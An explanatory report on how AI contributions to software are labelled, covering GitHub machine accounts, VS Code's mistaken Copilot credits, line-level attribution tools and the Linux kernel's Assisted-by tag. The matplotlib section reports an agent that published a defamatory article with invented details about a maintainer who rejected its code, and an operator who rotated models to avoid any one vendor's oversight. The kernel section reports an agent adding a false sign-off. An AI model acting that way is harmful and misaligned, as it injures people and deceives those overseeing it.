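An agent can also have an account that isn't tied to its vendor. The version of GitHub's terms of service that took effect on 27 April 2026 allows only humans to create accounts, but a person may set up a "machine account" solely for automated tasks. That person accepts the terms on its behalf, supplies a valid email address and is responsible for its actions. Several people may direct a machine account, but its owner is ultimately responsible for what it does. Someone with a free personal account may also have one free machine account.

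The terms are just as strict about personal accounts. Users are responsible for everything that happens under their account, even when someone else posts it. If Claude Code uses Dana's login to submit harmful code, Dana answers to GitHub for it, whether or not a label mentions the agent. (This is a contract between her and GitHub. It doesn't settle what she might owe to anyone the code harms.)

Labels don't affect responsibility to GitHub, but they do affect what other users can see. GitHub ends the name of an app's account in "[bot]", but a machine account is technically an ordinary user account and has no such ending. The terms for machine accounts don't require a public notice that a machine is at work, and the owner's real name is optional. Other users have to rely on what the owner or the agent puts in the profile.

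### The matplotlib dispute

In February 2026 an agent with its own GitHub account tried to contribute to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Matplotlib's volunteer maintainers were already struggling with poor contributions made with coding agents. They had begun to require that any new code involve a human who could show that they understood it, according to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* by Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers.

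The account, crabby-rathbun, opened a pull request intended to make the code slightly faster, in response to an issue marked "Good first issue", meaning one suitable for newcomers. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, thought the pull request was clearly AI-generated. He also noticed a row of crustacean emoji in the account's profile, a likely reference to OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. The account's website was more explicit, and Shambaugh relied on it when he closed the pull request. DeepakNess's *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer* reproduces Shambaugh's comment, which begins "Per your website you are an OpenClaw AI agent" and explains that the issue was for human contributors.

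The maintainer based his decision directly on a label, though he had to go to another website to find it. He learned from it that he was dealing with an agent, but not who had set up the agent or which model it used. A pull request from Copilot would at least have included the name of the person who assigned the task. Even that wouldn't have met matplotlib's policy, since a name in a co-author line doesn't show that the person understands the code.

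About half an hour later, the agent posted a link to an article on its blog that attacked Shambaugh by name. It had looked through his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, and it blamed the rejection on insecurity and fear of competition. Shambaugh says it also presented invented details as fact. By the next day the agent had published an apology, according to *WTF*, Mossdorf's report for the German news site heise.

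The agent mainly argued that maintainers should judge the code and ignore who submitted it. This argument has some force against rules based on labels, because a label doesn't show whether the code is good, but it is weak in this case. Shambaugh explains in a second post that he wanted a beginner to learn from the issue, and that he spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to fix it himself. An agent that solved it would defeat that purpose however good its code was. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have merged the change anyway.

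Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. Some readers believed the article even though it was openly the work of an AI agent. His estimate is informal, but it is a reason to doubt that a label alone protects the target of an attack.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator had given the agent its own accounts and told it to find projects, write code and open pull requests on a schedule. They also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator claimed that they gave the agent little guidance and neither asked for the article nor read it before it appeared. Shambaugh finds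 this believable, but the evidence is mostly the word of an anonymous person with an obvious interest in denying responsibility.

Under GitHub's current terms, the owner of a machine account would be responsible for its conduct on GitHub either way, but the terms don't help Shambaugh find out who the owner is. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record. The account has since stopped posting.

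## VS Code's mistaken Copilot credits and how much AI work a label should cover

When Claude Code labels a commit it made, an agent certainly took part. Labelling is harder in a code editor, where people make their own commits and the changes may come from the person, an AI tool or both. The editor therefore has to track the source of each edit. In spring 2026 Microsoft got this wrong in VS Code, its widely used free editor, and credited Copilot with code that people had written without it.

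Copilot works in VS Code in three ways. It offers inline completions, which are suggestions for the next few words or lines that appear as someone types and that the person presses a key to accept. It answers questions in a chat window. It can also work as an agent that edits files itself.

### From off to all and back

In March 2026, version 1.110 of VS Code introduced a setting called `git.addAICoAuthor`, which can add a co-author trailer naming Copilot to a user's commits. It has three values:

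- `off` adds nothing.
- `chatAndAgent` adds the trailer if Copilot's chat or agent helped with the changes.
- `all` adds it for any help from Copilot, including a single inline completion.

The setting was initially off by default, according to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*. Arthur writes in *VS Code Now Credits Copilot on Every Commit by Default* that a member of the VS Code team opened a one-line pull request on 15 April to change the default to `all`. Her colleague Dmitriy Vasyura merged it the next day. Microsoft didn't mention the change in its release notes or otherwise notify users.

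Press accounts disagree about the dates and versions. TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow* places the change in March, but Microsoft only introduced the setting then, with its default still off. An early complaint on the programmers' forum Hacker News was titled *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author*. Mossdorf reported for heise that the default was `chatAndAgent` in a quick test of version 1.118. Microsoft therefore seems to have narrowed the default once before turning the feature off in version 1.119.

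The new default exposed a bug that made VS Code add the trailer to commits with no work by Copilot, even for people who had disabled all of the editor's AI features. VS Code also added the trailer after the user had finished writing the commit message, so nobody could see it in the message box and delete it. One developer threw away a message Copilot had drafted, wrote a new one by hand, and still found Copilot named as co-author in the project's history.

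Vasyura apologised on Hacker News in early May for turning the feature on without enough checking. He said that some customers expect an editor to mark AI-generated code and that many similar tools do so. He agreed with the complaints about the bug, writing that the feature "should not be reporting changes that were not done by AI". He promised to fix the detection and to set the default back to `off` until then. It's FOSS reports that a single pull request did both, but OSTechNix's *VS Code AI Co-Author Controversy Explained* says that only the default had changed and the repairs were still to come.

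How the bug got through is less clear. According to Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs*, Vasyura confirmed in a separate comment that testing had caught the bug and that Microsoft shipped the feature anyway. That is hard to reconcile with an apology for too little checking.

### What users objected to

Windows Central quotes a user who had never wanted co-author lines in their commits and complained that they now risked looking as if they used an AI tool their company had not approved. The user thought this could lead to people losing their jobs. The harm would come from a label that was false, invisible when the user made the commit, and visible afterwards to everyone with access to the project.

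Others worried about copyright, according to The Decoder's *Co-pilot becomes a co-author in VS Code without being asked*, and many suspected Microsoft of inflating Copilot's usage figures. Vasyura denied any ill intent. The change to the default fits either explanation.

In the FreeBSD forum thread *VS Code inserting 'Co-Authored-by Copilot' into commits regardless of usage*, one commenter asked what would happen to the commits that already had the line. Turning the setting off doesn't remove it from them. Deleting the line means replacing the commit, and every later commit built on it, with new ones. That is easy if the work hasn't been shared yet, but on a busy project it disrupts everyone who has a copy, so many of the false labels have probably stayed.

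False labels also help people who use AI and want to hide it. A commenter in *This could cost people their jobs*, a forum thread about the Windows Central article, pointed out that such people could now say that they wrote everything themselves and that VS Code adds the line to every commit.

In the earlier symbols (*a* for the AI-made share, *d* for the disclosure rate and *f* for the rate of false labels), the argument looks like this:

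chance that a labelled item is AI-made = *a·d* / [*a·d* + (1 − *a*)·*f*]

A labelled commit is more likely than the average commit to be AI-made only if AI commits are labelled more often than human ones. In the invented project, agents made 400 of 1,000 commits, and 100 of those 400 have a label. If a faulty editor also labels 200 of the 600 human commits, only 100 of the 300 labelled commits are AI-made (33%), compared with 300 of the 700 unlabelled ones (43%). A reviewer looking for AI-made commits would then do slightly better to check the unlabelled ones.

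Nothing suggests that the real incident had so large an effect. In the August scan, the monthly share of labelled commits did not jump in April or May. The incident probably harmed individuals whose commits carried the wrong line more than it distorted the overall counts.

### A true label can still be useless

If Microsoft had repaired the detection perfectly but kept `all` as the default, a programmer who wrote 300 lines by hand and accepted one completion, perhaps a closing bracket, would still have Copilot listed as co-author of the whole commit. The label would be true, but a reviewer couldn't use it to tell this commit from one that Copilot wrote entirely.

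The `chatAndAgent` setting avoids that case by crediting Copilot according to which tool was used. It credits Copilot for one spelling correction made through the chat but not for fifty accepted completions. This rule is easy for software to apply, but it only loosely tracks how much of the code came from a model.

When Microsoft turned the feature off, it stopped the false labels but also the true ones. Unless users turn it back on, VS Code leaves the trailer off even those commits that Copilot's agent wrote in full.

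### Seven levels of assistance

People who choose their own labels face the same problem of where to draw the line. In July 2026, while Linux kernel developers were arguing about whether to keep their rule on disclosing AI help, Burkov (2026) replied to a proposal titled *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* with a question: how much help from a large language model (LLM) calls for a label? He listed seven possibilities for a patch, the kernel developers' word for a change sent in for review:

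1. The model writes the patch in one go.
2. The model writes the patch, and the person carefully reviews every line.
3. The model helps to explore possible designs, and the person writes the patch.
4. The model helps to debug or reproduce a fault, and the person writes the fix after fully understanding it.
5. The model reviews a patch that the person wrote.
6. The model helps the person to research some of the existing code.
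7. The person learns something useful from the AI summary above a page of Google results.

Burkov labels his own work at levels 1 and 2 and leaves levels 3 to 5 unlabelled. He hopes most people agree that levels 6 and 7 need no label. He argues that if developers labelled levels 3 to 5, nearly every patch would count as AI-assisted and the distinction would lose its meaning. He suspects this ambiguity is partly why kernel developers disagree about the label's value.

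His threshold is whether the model wrote the code he is submitting. That test is fairly clear, and people can usually answer it from memory, but it can miss the AI involvement that matters most. A model that proposes a bad design at level 3 may do more harm than one that writes thirty lines of routine code at level 2, and a reviewer might want to know about the design. The list also has no level for a mostly handwritten patch that includes one generated function. Burkov himself points out that it leaves open whether help with the English text of a patch or an email should count.

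Written policies vary just as much. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, examined 1,000 popular GitHub projects and found 118 with rules on AI in contributions, of which 60 require disclosure. Some set the threshold with words such as "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful", which leaves each contributor to decide what those words mean.

Some projects have more exact rules, but the rules differ. Biome, one of the projects that Hora and Robbes quote, asks contributors to disclose any kind of AI assistance. Graphite's *AI contribution policy* exempts single-line completions that the contributor would have written anyway, requires disclosure of chat-generated snippets under 40 lines, and bans pull requests written by agents. Coder's *AI Contribution Guidelines* apply only if AI generated most of the pull request. A contributor who puts a 30-line function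 from a chatbot into 200 lines of their own code would have to disclose it to Biome and Graphite but not to Coder.

These differences partly reflect what each project's maintainers want to know. Graphite's maintainers want to keep out nearly all generated code, so they need to know about even small amounts. Coder's maintainers accept such code and care more that a human takes responsibility for it.

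### Saying what the AI did

One way around the threshold problem is to keep a single label and add detail to it. Ryabitsev (2026), replying to another kernel patch, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, described an experiment with roles in brackets:

```
Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]
```

Ryabitsev had already used this line in a commit to b4, a tool for handling kernel patches. It lists what the model did but leaves out the model's name, which some developers regard as free advertising. It can name other tools, such as the code-analysis program Coccinelle. He didn't ask for the format to go into that version of the kernel's rule, but he said it was fairly easy to request in `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions for coding agents.

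Role tags make it possible to label Burkov's level 3 without making it look like level 1. A patch tagged `[design]` has handwritten code, while `[codegen]` means that AI wrote at least some of the code. The tags don't show how much AI contributed, so `[codegen]` could mean one function or the entire patch. They also depend on the agent to describe its own part, and an agent that joins late may have no record of a design discussion the person had with a different chatbot the day before.

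PicoClaw, an open-source project whose developers relied heavily on AI to build it, asks for amounts instead. Its template for pull requests has a section on AI, and according to PicoClaw's guidelines, every contributor has to choose one of three levels:

- **Fully AI-generated:** AI wrote the code, and the contributor reviewed and validated it.
- **Mostly AI-generated:** AI produced the draft, and the contributor made significant modifications.
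- **Mostly human-written:** the contributor led, and AI provided suggestions or nothing at all.

The guidelines also state that no level carries a stigma. Because everyone has to choose a level, a blank answer means that someone skipped the question, whereas a missing trailer is ambiguous. But the lowest level undoes some of this advantage because it groups people who used no AI with people who took many suggestions, so someone counting AI-assisted pull requests couldn't use it. The middle level also uses the word "significant".

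Labels can be much more detailed. spinellis.gr's *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026) proposes separate lines in the commit message for the tool, the model, a summary of the task, each prompt and even a transcript of the model's reasoning. Developers may leave out whatever they don't have, and the proposal prioritizes consistency within a project over completeness. The prompts might help a later programmer understand strange code. But a long session can contain dozens of them, and including them all would make it hard to find the explanation of the change, which is what most people open a commit message to read.

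### Recording who wrote each line

These labels all apply to a whole commit or pull request. Two projects instead try to record where each line came from, using software that monitors the work as it happens.

Git AI is a free Git extension that is now part of OpenAI, which also makes one of the agents Git AI tracks. By its own account, Git AI identifies an agent's code by tracking changes to files rather than guessing from the code's style. Each time a supported agent writes to a file or runs a command, the agent triggers a checkpoint, which compares the files with their state at the previous checkpoint and marks the new lines as the agent's. If the person edits the files between the agent's turns, a checkpoint marks those lines as human.

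When somebody commits, Git AI combines the checkpoints into a Git note, which is text attached to a commit without changing the commit's message or ID. The note lists which agent session wrote which lines of each file. It also gives each session's agent, model and human author, with a link to the conversation, which Git AI stores elsewhere. People browsing the history won't see the note unless they ask Git to show it. Because a note belongs to one commit ID, Git AI has to write a new one whenever someone replaces the commit.

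Git AI counts every added line, including blank ones, as human, AI or unknown, according to its *CLI Reference*. The three counts add up to the number of added lines that Git reports, leaving out automatically generated files by default. There is no category for a line that a person and an agent wrote together. If someone edits an agent's line before committing it, the line counts as human, although Git AI can separately record how many of a session's lines people overrode. The statistics also include a figure for AI lines "accepted" without human edits, which is currently the same as the number of AI lines.

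Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a format for such records, also called Agent Trace, as a draft for comment, version 0.1.0. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Git AI, Cloudflare, Google's coding agent Jules and others as backers of the format. A record must have a version number, an ID, a time and a list of files. For each file, it gives ranges of lines, grouped by the conversation that produced them, and can name the model. Each range can be labelled `human`, `ai`, `mixed` or `unknown`. The `mixed` label covers both AI output that a person edited and human code that an AI edited.

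The draft lets each tool's developer decide when to make a record and where to keep it. The sample code that Cursor published with the draft makes a record when a file changes. The draft also doesn't define how much editing turns an `ai` range into a `mixed` one, so two tools could follow it correctly and produce different records for the same file.

Later edits can also hide an agent's work from a reader using Agent Trace. To find out who wrote a line, the reader uses Git's "blame" command to find the commit that last changed it, then looks up the record for that commit. If Ola Lind corrects a spelling mistake in an agent's line a month later, the search leads to the record of her edit instead of the agent's record, which is still on file under the older commit. A record can also include a hash of a range's text, so that software can recognise the code if someone moves it. But editing one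 character in a 16-line range would break the match for all 16 lines.

### One file of 60 lines

Suppose Dana Reyes needs a new script. She asks Copilot's agent in VS Code how to organise it and has the agent write 40 lines. She rewrites lines 11 to 16, which handled dates badly, and types another 20 lines below the agent's code, accepting a Copilot completion for line 50. Finally, she has the agent run the script, and then she commits the file.

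Of its 60 lines, 34 are as the agent wrote them, 6 are the agent's lines as rewritten by Dana, 19 are Dana's own and 1 is the completion. The schemes would describe the file like this:

| Scheme | Label or record | Who or what fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code, `all` or `chatAndAgent` | Copilot as co-author | The editor |
| Burkov's threshold | An "Assisted-by" line, for level 1 or 2 | Dana |
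| Ryabitsev's role tags | `LLM [design, codegen]` | The agent |
| PicoClaw's levels | Mostly AI-generated | Dana |
| Git AI | 34 AI lines and 26 human lines | Software |
| Agent Trace, at its most detailed | 35 `ai`, 6 `mixed` and 19 `human` lines | Software |

Git AI's note would give the agent's lines as ranges, roughly like this:

```
src/export.py
  session_1 1-10,17-40
```

These ranges omit the completion in line 50 because Git AI identifies AI code from agents' actions, and accepting a completion isn't one. The line would presumably count as Dana's. An Agent Trace tool could record it as `ai` if the tool tracks completions. A simpler tool might record only once, when the agent saved the file, so it would mark lines 1 to 40 as `ai` and miss Dana's corrections. The AI share of the same file could therefore be 57%, 58% or 67%, depending on the tool.

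Suppose that instead of rewriting six lines, Dana renames a variable that appears in 30 of the agent's 40 lines. Under Git AI's documented rule, those 30 lines would count as human-written, and the AI share would fall much further, to 10 lines in 60, or 17%, even though the agent's logic is unchanged. PicoClaw's form might handle this better, because Dana would know that renaming a variable is not a significant modification.

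### Precise numbers and wrong numbers

Line records can also be wrong because of programming mistakes. In February 2026 a GitHub user, muraalee (2026), reported that Agent Trace's sample code credited Claude Code with lines it had not changed. When Claude Code edits a file, it supplies some of the surrounding text along with the new text. The sample code counted all of it, so an edit that added one line was recorded as three lines.

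This is a smaller version of the VS Code bug, and it affects small edits most. Two extra lines triple the count for a one-line fix but add only 5% to a 40-line one. An agent that makes many small corrections to human code would get far too much credit.

Git AI has made the opposite error, failing to credit AI work. An older version of its documentation warned that tools that tidy code layout could cause AI-written lines to be recorded as human, and that copying AI code to another place lost its attribution. Git AI now lists the layout problem as solved, but renaming a file with Git's own command still loses the record. These errors would not be obvious to someone reading "57% AI" in a report, whereas anyone can see that "mostly AI-generated" is a rough judgement.

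The schemes also require different kinds of effort. Filling in PicoClaw's form takes a few seconds for each pull request. Git AI takes no effort after installation, but every contributor has to install it and use agents that support it. A company can arrange that for its own programmers, but a volunteer project that accepts changes from strangers can hardly insist on it, and its records would be incomplete if only some contributors agreed.

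Companies also have more use for the results. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), an entry in the consultancy's guide to new technology, reports early interest from teams that want to trace changes more closely, and rates the format as worth assessing. If a fault turns up a year later in line 23 of Dana's script, a line record could lead an engineer to the conversation in which the agent wrote that line, while a label on the whole commit would show only that an agent was involved.

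The exact number of lines matters less to someone deciding today whether to accept a change. Burkov's levels 1 and 2 could produce identical line records, because in both cases the model wrote all the code and the person changed none of it. The two levels differ in whether anyone read the code, but Git AI would count the lines as accepted either way. At levels 3 to 5 the person types all the code, so a line record may show no AI involvement even if the design came entirely from a model.

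The agent could draft a role tag, and the sender could add a sentence about what they checked. Together these would give a reviewer most of what they need, with little work for either side. If Dana wrote that she had read every line and tested the date handling, Ola could decide where to look more closely. Her review would be much the same whether the agent wrote 34 of the lines or 40.

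## The Linux kernel's Assisted-by tag

Linux kernel developers have argued since mid-2025 about what reviewers need to know when AI helps with a change. In February 2026 they began to require an "Assisted-by" trailer in the commit messages of such changes. They shortened it in July and agreed in October to drop it. Most of the argument took place on public mailing lists.

Kernel developers also send most of their changes by email. A contributor sends a patch to the maintainer of the part of the kernel it changes, such as networking or a file system. The maintainer reviews it, applies it and passes it on to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and makes the final decision on what goes in. Kernel developers usually call trailers "tags".

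### A patch without a label

In June 2025 Sasha Levin, a kernel developer at Nvidia, gave a conference talk about using LLMs for kernel work. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reported on the talk in *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025). Steven Rostedt, a maintainer, learned from the article that an LLM had written an entire patch he had accepted from Levin.

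A month later, in the discussion of Gilbert's *[RFC PATCH] docs* (2025), Rostedt wrote that if he had known, he would have examined the patch more thoroughly and found a very minor mistake. A Tom's Hardware article reposted on SoylentNews makes the mistake sound worse, describing a loss of performance in Linux 6.15 that review and testing had missed. It also reports that Torvalds admitted the patch had not had a proper review, partly because it had no label.

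This evidence is unusually concrete because it connects a missing label to one reviewer, one patch and one mistake, although people often feel sure afterwards that they would have caught an error. Levin is an experienced kernel developer, so the case for a label did not rest only on mistakes by careless newcomers.

### Choosing a tag

Gilbert proposed a "Generated-by" tag for any patch in which an automated tool had generated a substantial part. It would have covered older tools such as Coccinelle as well as AI, and contributors would have included the prompt where possible. He gave several reasons:

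- Some people worry about the copyright status of AI code, so it should be possible to trace it.
- The makers of tools that work well deserve credit.
- People who have to record their use of AI might check its output more carefully.
- If one tool often misses a certain kind of error, a tag would help developers find its patches.
- Projects that ban AI code might need to know before they copy code from the kernel.

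Kees Cook, another kernel developer, asked what software would use such a tag. Konstantin Ryabitsev wanted the information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. Reviewers read this email, but Git doesn't store it in the commits. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) reports that Jakub Kicinski also thought the information mattered only during review, and that putting it in the permanent history gave the tools free advertising. Cook later accepted that a tag could help track down every patch from one tool, and most of the others favoured a tag too.

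Levin suggested using the kernel's existing tag for joint authors, "Co-developed-by". Rostedt similarly suggested crediting an AI tool whenever a person would get credit for the same help. Levin then asked how far this would extend, since an ordinary code checker can also write a line of code when it proposes a fix. David Hildenbrand and Ryabitsev suggested a new tag, "Assisted-by", which avoids calling the tool an author.

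### Why an agent can't sign off

Labelling an LLM's work with "Co-developed-by" is a problem because the kernel's rules normally require a "Signed-off-by" line from each co-developer. By adding that line, a person certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that they wrote the change or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence. Cook illustrated the problem with a sign-off for an LLM that used the address `not@human.with.legal.standing`. Such a line would imply that the LLM had agreed to the certificate, which it couldn't do.

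The rule the kernel eventually adopted, in its documentation page *AI Coding Assistants*, therefore forbids agents to add "Signed-off-by". The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility.

This makes a person responsible for every patch, but it can't ensure that the person knows enough to vouch for it. An LLM may reproduce copyrighted code from its training data, and Michal Hocko asked how maintainers were supposed to tell. Levin answered that the submitter vouches for the code by signing off. But the submitter is probably no better able to tell than the maintainer, as Corbet pointed out, so an honest sign-off can still be wrong.

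### A rule that was easy to miss

The Maintainers Summit is an annual meeting of about 30 invited kernel developers. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), attendees at the 2025 summit agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to write down these points but did not commit to enforcing them.

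He posted his draft, Levin's *[PATCH v2] docs*, on 23 December. It also put a notice in the kernel's README, the introductory file, telling any AI coding assistant to read the new rules before contributing. Torvalds merged the document on 10 February 2026 for Linux 7.0, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*. The required label had this form:

```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
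```

The tag's last two fields were optional and meant for specialised analysis tools such as Coccinelle. Contributors were not supposed to list basic tools such as compilers and editors.

In January the developers also discussed separate guidelines on tool-generated content. Lorenzo Stoakes wanted the guidelines to address "AI slop", meaning worthless AI-generated patches. Torvalds called this pointless because people who send slop won't label their patches, according to Root.cz's *Linus se vyjádřil k AI v jádře*. In his view, documentation is for people who act in good faith.

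He was right that a label rule can't stop such senders, but it can still help with patches from honest contributors, such as Levin's. If a maintainer gives labelled patches extra scrutiny, though, that scrutiny falls on people who follow the rules and misses the worst patches, unless the maintainer recognises them in some other way.

In March Bart Van Assche reported that checkpatch, the kernel's script for checking patches before submission, flagged the new tag as a problem. Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and writes for LWN, noticed that the main guide to submitting patches did not mention the requirement to use it. Corbet's *[PATCH] docs* added a short section, which he hoped a few more contributors would see. Jeff Layton's later patch would have deleted that section, including its warning that leaving the tag out "may impede the acceptance of your work", which was the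 firmest penalty the rule had.

### Useful to some maintainers, pointless to others

The dispute began in earnest on 1 July 2026, when Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, complained that the kernel's history had turned into free advertising for AI companies. He saw no use in naming tools and models, and said that apart from the core contributors, most people didn't care about disclosure and left it out. He preferred to scrap the requirement but offered a compromise in which the tag would read only "Assisted-by: LLM".

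Corbet replied with two reasons for naming the model. If a court ruled against a particular LLM in a copyright case, developers could find the commits it might have tainted. They could do the same if a model turned out to be prone to a certain type of security flaw. He couldn't guess whether either would ever prove useful. Mark Brown remembered a third reason, to help maintainers assess patches from different tools.

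Corbet also found the tags on 706 commits, about 5% of the total, in 7.2-rc1, the first release candidate (test version) of Linux 7.2. He argued that the project should either enforce the rule seriously or drop it, because a rule that everybody ignores is "less than useful".

The next day Layton proposed dropping the rule, arguing that people did not follow it consistently, that it advertised proprietary LLMs, and that nobody had made clear why the kernel needed the information.

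Three maintainers answered that they did use it, or at least the information in it:

- **Greg Kroah-Hartman** found the tag useful for many patches in the parts of the kernel he looks after. Kroah-Hartman did not care which tool it named, and later added that he had no interest in statistics. He wanted to know how to review the patch in front of him. If he suspected that someone had left the tag out, he could ask.
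- **Stoakes** reported the same experience. He thought the tags useful even if "possibly very" incomplete, and wanted contributors to add how much of the patch an LLM had generated.
- **Laurent Pinchart** used the information to decide how to review a patch and what priority to give it. But Pinchart did not need a tag for this, and any note that a person could read when the patch arrived would do.

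This is evidence that a label can change what reviewers do, but it comes from a few people describing their own habits. Nobody compared how many mistakes they found with and without the label. The evidence also doesn't show how common the habit was. According to a later account of the 2026 summit, few maintainers were asking contributors about AI at all.

Pinchart's use of the label also gives contributors a reason to leave it out. If a maintainer gives AI-assisted patches a lower priority, contributors who disclose their use of AI wait longer than those who don't. One reply to Brauner pointed out a risk in leaving it out, since maintainers will trust a contributor less if they discover that the contributor deliberately ignored the rule. That risk is small if nobody asks. Another reply predicted that newcomers would have to start with no trust and earn it, which maintainers could require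 without a label.

### One word instead of a model name

Brauner's compromise won. On 22 July Corbet posted a version for the kernel's documentation, Brauner's *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (2026), with Stoakes and Layton among its reviewers. The new form was simply:

```
Assisted-by: LLM [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
```

This dealt with the complaint about advertising and still gave Kroah-Hartman the information he wanted. But it ruled out both uses that Corbet had listed, because nobody can search for one model's commits if they are all tagged "LLM". Contributors still had to decide how much help called for the tag, the question Burkov had raised with his seven levels.

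The change also weakened the argument for putting the label in the commit message. A permanent record makes sense if somebody may need to find a model's code years later. If the label is only meant to make maintainers take extra care during review, it is no longer needed once they have accepted the patch.

### Two agents and a missing file

The agents themselves may have left out some of the missing labels. By August the Linux kernel documentation included a procedure for AI assistants that find and fix bugs. The assistant should try to reproduce the bug, test its fix and state what it couldn't test. It should add "Assisted-by", leave out "Signed-off-by" and never send anything itself. The assistant can follow this procedure only if it finds and reads the page.

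In September Levin proposed adding an `AGENTS.md` file to the kernel. Many coding agents look for a file of that name when they start work in a project. Levin's file only pointed to the README, which pointed in turn to the rules for coding assistants. Phoronix's *Linux Kernel Developers Consider Adding AGENTS.md To Help Guide AI/LLM Agents* describes an informal test that he gave as his reason:

| | Without `AGENTS.md` | With `AGENTS.md` |
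|---|---|---|
| First agent | Added "Signed-off-by" and its own form of AI label | Followed the kernel's rules |
| Second agent | Added no AI label | Followed the kernel's rules |

Two unnamed agents are too few to estimate how often this happens. But the test shows that someone can send an unlabelled patch without trying to hide anything. A contributor who used the second agent and hadn't read the rules might not realise that the label was missing.

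The first agent disclosed its involvement, but a search for "Assisted-by" would not have found its patch. It also added a sign-off, which was more serious than the missing label because it looked like a legal certification that no person had made.

Some developers objected to the cost of having agents read the README and all the linked documents. AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, and this reading uses many more tokens. A shorter file written for agents might avoid the extra cost, but it would have to repeat some of the rules, and somebody would have to update both copies.

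### What ten per cent can mean

Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that LWN counted the tags again for Linux 7.3, up to the seventh release candidate. Of 18,533 non-merge changes, 1,884 (10.2%) had an "Assisted-by" tag, about twice the share in 7.2-rc1.

More contributors may have followed the rule, or the same proportion may have followed it while using AI more. The counts also cover different periods of development. A first release candidate contains mostly new material from the merge window, the two weeks in which Torvalds accepts it, while later candidates add fixes. If contributors use AI more often for fixes, the share would be higher in the longer count even if nobody's habits had changed.

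The disclosure rate implied by that figure depends on how many patches AI helped with. The table below covers several possibilities, assuming no labels are false. The last column shows the chance that AI helped with an unlabelled patch.

| True AI-assisted share | AI-assisted patches | Disclosure rate | Chance for an unlabelled patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2% | 1,884 | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 3,707 | 51% | 11% |
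| 40% | 7,413 | 25% | 33% |
| 60% | 11,120 | 17% | 55% |
| 90% | 16,680 | 11% | 89% |

Nobody knows which row is closest, but LWN thinks the true share is much higher than 10%. At the 2026 summit Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors now use LLMs. He was talking about people rather than patches, so his figure doesn't correspond to the bottom row of the table. If nine in ten contributors each used an LLM for a third of their patches, and everyone sent the same number of patches, the true share would be 30% and the disclosure rate about 34%. Some of Airlie's 90% may also use LLMs only to research existing code or review their own work, which Burkov, for one, would not label.

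The size of recent releases gives only a rough idea of how plausible the lower rows are. According to Phoronix's *The Linux 7.4 Merge Window Is Easily The Largest In Kernel History*, the merge window brought in 12,468 commits for Linux 7.0 and 16,267 for 7.3, and Phoronix attributes much of the recent growth to AI. If AI had helped with all of the additional commits and no others, AI-assisted commits would have made up 23% of the 7.3 merge window. The actual share could be lower if the growth had other causes, or far higher, since people also use AI for patches they would have written anyway.

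The table also shows how both sides in July could be right. In the 40% row, a maintainer who sees no label should lower their estimate of the chance that AI took part only from 40% to 33%, so a missing label is almost worthless as evidence. A maintainer who does see a label still learns that AI took part. Layton's complaint about incomplete data therefore matters a great deal to anyone who wants to count AI patches, but much less to Kroah-Hartman, who only wanted to know how to review the labelled ones.

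The same limit applies to a suggestion in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* (Constantin, 2026). After Torvalds half-jokingly blamed AI for the unusually large second release candidate of Linux 7.3, Constantin noted that the kernel already had a tag that could settle the matter. A low count of tagged commits would not have ruled out AI as the cause, though a very high count would have confirmed it.

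### The decision in Prague

The 2026 summit took place in Prague on 8 October. According to Linux Stans' summary of LWN's report, some contributors still had not read the rule by then, and others knew it but did not disclose their use of LLMs, partly because they feared a backlash. Corbet again told the others to enforce the requirement or drop it. Brauner called the tag pointless. Torvalds thought that many people were ashamed to admit using the tools and worried that a compulsory tag might scare them off using AI.

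Shuah Khan still found the tag useful, but the meeting agreed to abandon it. Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed "Not-assisted-by" instead, and Arnd Bergmann said that would help him decide whom to spend time helping. If most patches are AI-assisted, a label for the exceptions could be more informative. However, contributors would have more reason to fake it than "Assisted-by", because it could win them more of a maintainer's attention.

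Levin, who had written the original rule, posted a patch to remove it the next day. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman now supported removing it. In July he had wanted the project to get people to follow the rule instead.

Pinchart objected. He had seen little value in the trailer itself, but he wanted another way to disclose AI use, and he thought the kernel still needed to set clear expectations about AI even if some contributors ignored them. On 13 October Torvalds sarcastically told him to stop using compilers and write his code in assembly language, the low-level code that compilers produce, to prove that he understood it. Torvalds' serious point was that contributors must understand what they submit, and that their choice of tool doesn't show whether they do.

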